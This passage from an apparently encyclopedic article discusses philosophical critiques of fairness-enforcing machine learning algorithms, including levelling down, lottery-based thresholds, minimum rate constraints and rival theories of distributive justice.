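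It can do so by combining two rules for A. One is a very strict threshold that selects 62.5% of ill people and no healthy people for treatment, and the other treats everyone. If the strict threshold applies 80% of the time and the other rule applies the remaining 20%, the true positive rate is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 and the false positive rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before and after |
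|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people treated | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Healthy people treated | 90 | 180 | 180 |

In group A, 20 more ill people go without treatment and 90 more healthy people get it, while nothing changes in group B. With the same values as before, average well-being in A falls from 9.18 to 8.7, B's existing level. This outcome invites the *levelling down* objection, which Derek Parfit raised against egalitarianism in general. An egalitarian can reply that equality has value even when nobody gains from it. But few would think it worth leaving 20 more people with a deadly disease untreated, and Weerts and colleagues see no other argument for the policy.

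The example also weakens the argument from incentives. Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of equalized odds as a lender's lost profit. In a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients in group A, so the hospital has a reason to improve the test only to the extent that it is accountable for their health. Even in lending, applicants bear some of the burden. In the credit data, people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan under equalized odds than under equal opportunity.

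Equal opportunity avoids this kind of levelling down, because lowering group B's threshold can raise its true positive rate to 0.9. But B's scores are less informative, so many more healthy people in B might then receive the treatment. Whether B gains depends on its ROC curve and on how bad the side effects are.

### When enforcement can be justified

Weerts and colleagues accept the algorithm in some cases. In résumé selection, for example, suppose prejudice has lowered the appraisal scores of everyone in group A by 5 points, and the employer invites applicants with a predicted score of at least 75. Applicants from group A then have to merit a score of 80 to be invited. Lowering their threshold to 70 holds both groups to the same standard. If the two groups' true abilities have the same distribution, enforcing parity makes exactly this correction, because equal selection rates require thresholds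 5 points apart.

The correction works because the bias is uniform. If half of group A had lost 10 points and the other half none, the average loss would still be 5, but a 5-point correction would leave the first half 5 points short and give the second half 5 points too many. Selection rates could still be equal even though some of the wrong people were invited. Weerts and colleagues observed in 2023 that most implementations do not model the bias, so the algorithm cannot distinguish these cases.

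Much the same is true of unjust life's bias. If unequal schooling has lowered one group's scores, a lower threshold for that group can compensate, provided someone knows how much the scores were lowered. This would not satisfy a strict luck egalitarian, who wants decisions to rest only on characteristics that people have chosen.

A different justification applies when places are scarce. If an employer can hold only a limited number of interviews, rejecting a strong applicant from group A frees a place for someone from group B. Group B can then gain from group A's loss, so the levelling down objection does not apply. If group B has suffered historical injustice, a wrongful rejection may also harm its members more. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an applicant from group A might be willing to give up a place for this reason. Many surely would not, but their willingness is unnecessary if they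 have no fair complaint. The argument also requires that the place go to group B, which the method does not guarantee, because it equalises error rates without fixing the number of positive predictions.

### Different standards for different groups

A common objection to separate thresholds is that they hold each group to a different standard. Weerts and colleagues take this objection from Ben Green. Two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because one is a man and the other a woman. This looks like a breach of formal equality of opportunity, and Weerts and colleagues describe it as technical bias that the developer deliberately adds.

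The objection fails where the data are biased, as in the appraisal example, because a single threshold on the recorded scores is itself a double standard. The cost formula provides another reply. If a wrongful refusal harms women more than men, equal concern for both leads to different thresholds. A single threshold also doesn't ensure equal treatment, because the model may already treat the groups differently when it computes the scores. In the credit data, among applicants who would have repaid, a single threshold made black applicants much less likely to qualify than white applicants.

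None of these replies answers the objection when the scores are accurate, the stakes are equal and the difference between the groups is just.

### Deciding by lot

Randomisation seems harder to defend, because two people with identical records can get different predictions, which violates the idea that like cases should be treated alike. Weerts and colleagues add that a good decision should rest on reasons, and that it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for a random one.

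For the last two points they rely on Keren and Teigen's *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), which asked students in Eindhoven about two accident victims and a single intensive care place. The older victim was blameless, while the younger one had caused the accident but had longer to live. Of those asked to weigh the arguments, 59% found them equally strong. Of those asked what to do, only 17% would toss a coin. When the question was about fairness, 36% chose the coin. Many people evidently dislike lotteries even when they see no stronger reason to choose one patient over the other. That makes it hard to persuade patients to accept a lottery, but does not show that using one is wrong.

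Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness often requires a lottery. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a *claim* to a good if fairness is a reason to give it to them. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second patient's claim no weight. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims gives both a chance. Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if a patient with a trivial claim beat one with an overwhelming claim. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose partial lotteries, in which the strongest claimants get the good outright and only people near the cut-off draw lots.

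Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, assuming that a quarter of people could get help finding work. When the help went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of them stayed unemployed for at least a year. Assigning half of the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points. In reply to the consistency objection, Jain and colleagues argue that if many employers use similar models, consistent predictions mean that the same people are rejected everywhere. In a simulation with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected utility by 2% and the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%.

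This defence hardly helps Hardt and colleagues' algorithm. It applies when people have competing claims to a scarce good, but the treatment in the disease example is not scarce, and healthy people have no claim to a treatment that would give them only side effects. Jain and colleagues also give people with stronger claims better odds, whatever their group, whereas in the levelling down example only members of group A face a lottery, and everyone in the lottery has the same 20% chance of treatment. Weerts and colleagues also deny that indecision can justify limiting the lottery to group A, because the doctors are not undecided about that group alone.

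There is also no limit on how many people the lottery can cover. In the example it includes everyone in A below the strict threshold, about 940 of 1,000 people. A smaller lottery can reach the same rates, but only if it includes some of the patients above the strict threshold, who are all ill and would otherwise have been certain of treatment. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues chose the range of scores that contained the fewest people, which keeps the lottery small but sets no upper limit. Weerts and colleagues argue that a poorly calibrated model, or one trained on few people from a group, can give a middling score to someone whose case is clear. This is their answer to anyone who defends the lottery on the ground that people with middling scores are uncertain cases.

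### Other algorithms

The objections to lotteries apply only to methods that randomise, and the complaint about different standards applies most directly to methods that use a person's group when making a decision. The Goodhart argument applies to any algorithm that maximises accuracy subject to a fairness metric, whether it changes the data, the training or the finished model. The example of patients without symptoms also applies to all these algorithms, because none of them can extract evidence that the data do not contain.

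Retraining the model might avoid levelling down, because it might raise a group's ROC curve, which adjusting thresholds cannot do. Weerts and colleagues recommend trying that first. But *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives reason to doubt that existing fairness-aware methods gain much this way. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using five popular fairness methods as well as ordinary training. They then took the most accurate underlying model for each task and adjusted only its group thresholds. At every level of inequality in error rates, this matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models. They tested only tabular data, not images or text, and measured overall accuracy, not which group lost by the adjustment. Still, the accuracy lost by equalising error rates does not seem to come from using too simple a method.

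Levelling down has also occurred in practice, with an algorithm that uses no group thresholds. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the audience of each housing advertisement resemble the audience eligible to see it. Its system does this by adjusting its bids to show the advertisement to different users. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system and one without. The system generally brought audiences closer to the target, but the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average. The study broke down reach by group only for a hair product advertisement, and both groups lost exposure in four of six comparisons. The campaigns were small, at $20 each, and the two versions ran on separate audiences, so competition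 from other advertisers may explain some of the difference.

The settlement's metric also illustrates the Goodhart argument, because it counts how often people see an advertisement, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. The loss of reach was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues instead split an advertiser's budget between the groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. They recommend measuring the number of people reached and requiring that total impressions not fall, neither of which the settlement required.

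## Rival views, reception and later use

Weerts and colleagues treat a metric, under the right assumptions, as a measure of how fairly a model distributes benefits and burdens. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, disagree about what metrics measure. Most theories of justice specify what each individual should get, and no real system achieves this exactly. According to Hertweck and colleagues, a group metric shows whether the departures from this ideal fall unfairly on some groups, which they call a *structural injustice*. Judging whether the distribution comes close enough to the ideal is a separate task that requires looking at individuals.

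They illustrate the difference with two examples. In the first, every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone from one small group. Grades hardly vary across the class, so the distribution is close to the ideal, but all the students graded too low are in one group. In the second, a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin. With enough applicants, approval rates are about the same in every group, so there is no structural injustice. But only about half of the people who could repay get a loan, so equally deserving people are treated very unequally.

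The algorithm Weerts recalled in her Cursor interview has the same flaw as the coin toss. It produced equal outcomes by working equally poorly for everyone, so it passes the test for groups but fails the one for individuals. Hertweck and colleagues set aside whether a coin toss is a proper way to decide on a loan, whereas Weerts and colleagues also object to the procedure itself.

If the ideal is equality, the two accounts nearly agree, because Hertweck and colleagues' group test then requires equal expected utility. They differ under *sufficientarianism*, the view that everyone should have enough. Suppose a person needs 10 units of food to survive. In one group of 100, 95 people have 10.1 units and 5 have none, an average of about 9.6. In another, 95 people have 9.9 units and 5 have 20, an average of about 10.4. The second group has the higher average, although 95 of its members starve.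 Hertweck and colleagues would therefore compare the share of each group that has enough.

Weerts and colleagues derive their conditions from egalitarian premises, so a welfare office that aims at sufficiency could not simply adopt them. However, Hertweck and colleagues' test depends on knowing who is equally deserving. If unjust circumstances have made a woman less able to repay a loan, someone has to decide whether she deserves it as much as a man who can repay. The distinction between just and unjust life's bias addresses that question, unlike the theory of departures from an ideal.

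### Patterns other than equality

Baumann and colleagues, including Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, break a group metric down into four choices. A developer must choose how to measure benefit to the decision subject, which groups to compare, which people within those groups have equal claims, and what pattern the benefits should follow. Demographic parity and equalized odds differ over who has equal claims, but both require equality. Baumann and colleagues also allow other patterns. Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarianism maximises total benefit but gives extra weight to the worst-off group. Sufficientarianism requires every group's expected benefit to reach a minimum.

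The earlier example of levelling down shows how much the choice of pattern matters. Enforcing equalized odds lowered group A's average well-being from 9.18 to 8.7 and left group B's at 8.7. The table applies each pattern to that change, assuming that nothing can raise B's average.

| Pattern | Before | After | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group averages | Gap of 0.48 | No gap | Required |
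| Maximin for groups | Lowest average 8.7 | Lowest average 8.7 | Allowed |
| Sufficiency for groups, minimum of 8.5 | Both groups above it | Both groups above it | Allowed |
| Prioritarianism, worst-off group counted twice | 26.58 | 26.10 | Ruled out |

Baumann and colleagues present maximin as a way to avoid levelling down. It works in their example of a cancer drug, because parity would make the minority worse off. But it doesn't rule out the change in the hospital case, because it ignores what happens to the better-off group. They also suggest combining equality with a guarantee that no group is worse off than it would be without the fairness requirement. (They write "better off", but must mean "worse off".) That guarantee would make levelling down impossible, so the hospital would have to leave group A as it is.

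Hertweck and colleagues object to applying maximin to group averages because the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average. They would look instead at the worst-off 5% of individuals, which in the example means 100 of the 2,000 people. Before levelling down, 40 of these 100 are ill and untreated, with a well-being of 0, and the other 60 have been treated and have a well-being of 6, so the average is 3.6. Afterwards, 60 are at 0 and the average falls to 2.4. Maximin for individuals therefore rules out levelling down in this case, though maximin for groups does not.

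A better pattern also weakens the Goodhart argument, because an algorithm that directly maximises the well-being of the worst-off group has fewer ways to go wrong. In the example of patients without symptoms, treating 40 more people in group A at random would lower that group's average from 9.3 to about 9.16, so maximin would reject doing so. But this calculation uses the true number of ill people, including 50 whom the test missed, and a hospital would have to estimate that number. Baumann and colleagues leave open how best to achieve a fair solution in practice, and Weerts and colleagues ask that question about algorithms.

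### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, looked for levelling down in practice. They ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular software toolkit, enforcing equal selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the algorithm raised the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the other. An example from IBM's toolkit, using German credit data, had the same result. They also cite a study of computer vision by Dominik Zietlow and others, in which most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

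They attribute this to choices the metrics leave unspecified. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving everybody, nobody or any equal share of each group. An algorithm that also maximises accuracy will change the least certain predictions in both groups, because changing these reduces accuracy least.

The toolkit results are not levelling down in the strict sense, since one group's rate improved, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the other group's loss was unnecessary. If a model misses lung cancer more often in Black patients than in white ones, a hospital can flag more Black patients as high risk until the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable. Closing the remaining gap by detecting fewer cancers in white patients would not help Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues, like Weerts and colleagues, make an exception for scarce goods. For example, a college that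 cannot afford to fund women's sport at the level of men's may have to cut the men's budget.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which they also call "levelling up", as a remedy. A developer sets a lowest acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. This removes the reason to harm group A, but it does not guarantee that group B benefits. Suppose the hospital in the levelling-down example requires a true positive rate of at least 80%. Group A is already at 90%, but the hospital has to lower the threshold for group B to raise its rate from 70% to 80%. Suppose this also raises B's false positive rate from 20% to 30%. Treating ten more ill people adds 60 points of well-being, but treating 90 more healthy people removes 360. B's average well-being falls from 8.7 to 8.4.

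The minimum rate would help group B only if needless treatment harmed a healthy person by less than two-thirds of a point, instead of 4. That may well be true of cancer screening, where a false alarm leads to unnecessary checks or scans. But a minimum rate is still a target, so the Goodhart argument applies to it. A minimum rate also leaves a gap, and Hertweck and colleagues point out that someone who regards the gap itself as a sign of injustice will still want equality.

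In their 2024 revision, Weerts and colleagues similarly suggest training models with several objectives at once, so that accuracy is sufficient in every group. They cite an article on automated machine learning that Weerts and Pechenizkiy wrote with others.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss harms that a count of treatments and errors leaves out. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. By contrast, when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Similarly, a developer could lower a model's performance for the majority so that a company cannot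 sell it until it works for everyone. Weerts and colleagues do not consider this argument for levelling down. It works only if the company holds the model back, because otherwise the protest harms patients.

### Predicting and allocating

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, would leave the predictions alone and correct injustice when allocating the good. In their example, an employment agency with a limited number of training places has to predict who will still be unemployed in six months and, separately, decide who gets a place. They want the prediction to describe the world as it is, including its injustices, so that the agency can choose an allocation rule that corrects them.

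Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women will still be out of work, and that the difference is due to discrimination against women. A model that satisfies demographic parity might predict unemployment for 40 of each. It would fail to flag at least 10 of the women who need help and wrongly flag at least 10 men, so an agency that uses it to give places to people at risk would give women too few. Weerts and colleagues raise the same objection with their disease example.

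Kuppler and colleagues also concluded that metrics should be used to detect injustice in society and should not make a prediction model less accurate. A year later, Weerts and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to extend moral reasoning explicitly from metrics to algorithms. Their claim still holds in a narrower form, because Kuppler and colleagues did not examine how any particular algorithm enforces a metric.

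Weerts and colleagues' distinction affects some algorithms more than others. An algorithm that alters the training data or the training process changes the predictions, so the agency may no longer see how large the injustice is. The method of Hardt, Price and Srebro keeps the original scores and changes only the cut-offs, which makes it more like a rule for allocation. For simplicity, Weerts and colleagues treat predictions as decisions, though they acknowledge that real decisions often involve several steps and people.

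The two papers disagree about errors. Kuppler and colleagues think everyone should face the same probability of a wrong prediction, whatever their true class. They argue that someone's true class may entitle them to more help, but not to fewer mistakes. They therefore prefer equal accuracy to equalized odds. But accuracy is also equal in Weerts and colleagues' counterexample. If the model in that example is used to detect a deadly disease, 10 ill people in group B go untreated and none in group A do.

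Kuppler and colleagues assume that a given amount of a resource is worth the same to everyone, which makes this difference easy to overlook. They also favour a second metric, an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, which would detect it. But it does not show which kind of mistake is worse for the patient.

### Citations of the paper

Baumann and colleagues cite *Does the End Justify the Means?* for the criticisms that standard metrics can lead to levelling down and that they compare decisions instead of consequences. They agree with both but do not take up the argument about algorithms. The citation in Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, is probably the same one.

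Hertweck and colleagues cite Pechenizkiy's 2017 paper with Gajane but not his later one with Weerts and Royakkers. The 2024 revision by Weerts and colleagues does not cite Baumann, Kuppler or Mittelstadt and their coauthors. The similarities between these works therefore come mostly from parallel reasoning rather than direct response. For example, Mittelstadt and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to fairness metrics in 2023, the year before Weerts and colleagues put it in their title.

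*When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong* (2024), a conference paper, makes the same point about methods that penalise a model during training for missing a fairness metric. It also warns against "cherry-picking", in which a developer selects individuals only to satisfy the metric.

### Who may choose the distribution

On any of these views, someone has to choose an ideal of justice, a value for each outcome or a minimum rate. Weerts and colleagues observe that this choice often falls to machine learning practitioners because it looks technical. They ask whether practitioners have the moral authority to decide what a just distribution is, and call this a problem of legitimacy. Following the philosopher Norman Daniels, they suggest supplementing distributive justice with *procedural* justice, which concerns how people reach a decision. In particular, they think developers should be open about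 the moral reasoning behind their designs.

Openness is only a partial answer, because a bank that publishes its reasons for preferring equalized odds has still made the choice alone, and an applicant who disagrees may have no way to change it. Weerts and colleagues also mention "meaningful participatory design", but do not say who should take part or who should settle disagreements. Kuppler and colleagues recommend an open debate with everyone involved, because political philosophers have not agreed on a theory of justice and probably never will. The four choices that Baumann and colleagues identify could serve as its agenda. In lending, for instance, participants would have to decide whether to count harm to borrowers who default, a harm that equal opportunity ignores.

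People can only debate a policy if they know its effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that developers usually report the gap between groups rather than each group's rates. In the levelling-down example, such a report would show that the gap had fallen to zero, but not that the hospital now missed 20 more ill people in group A.
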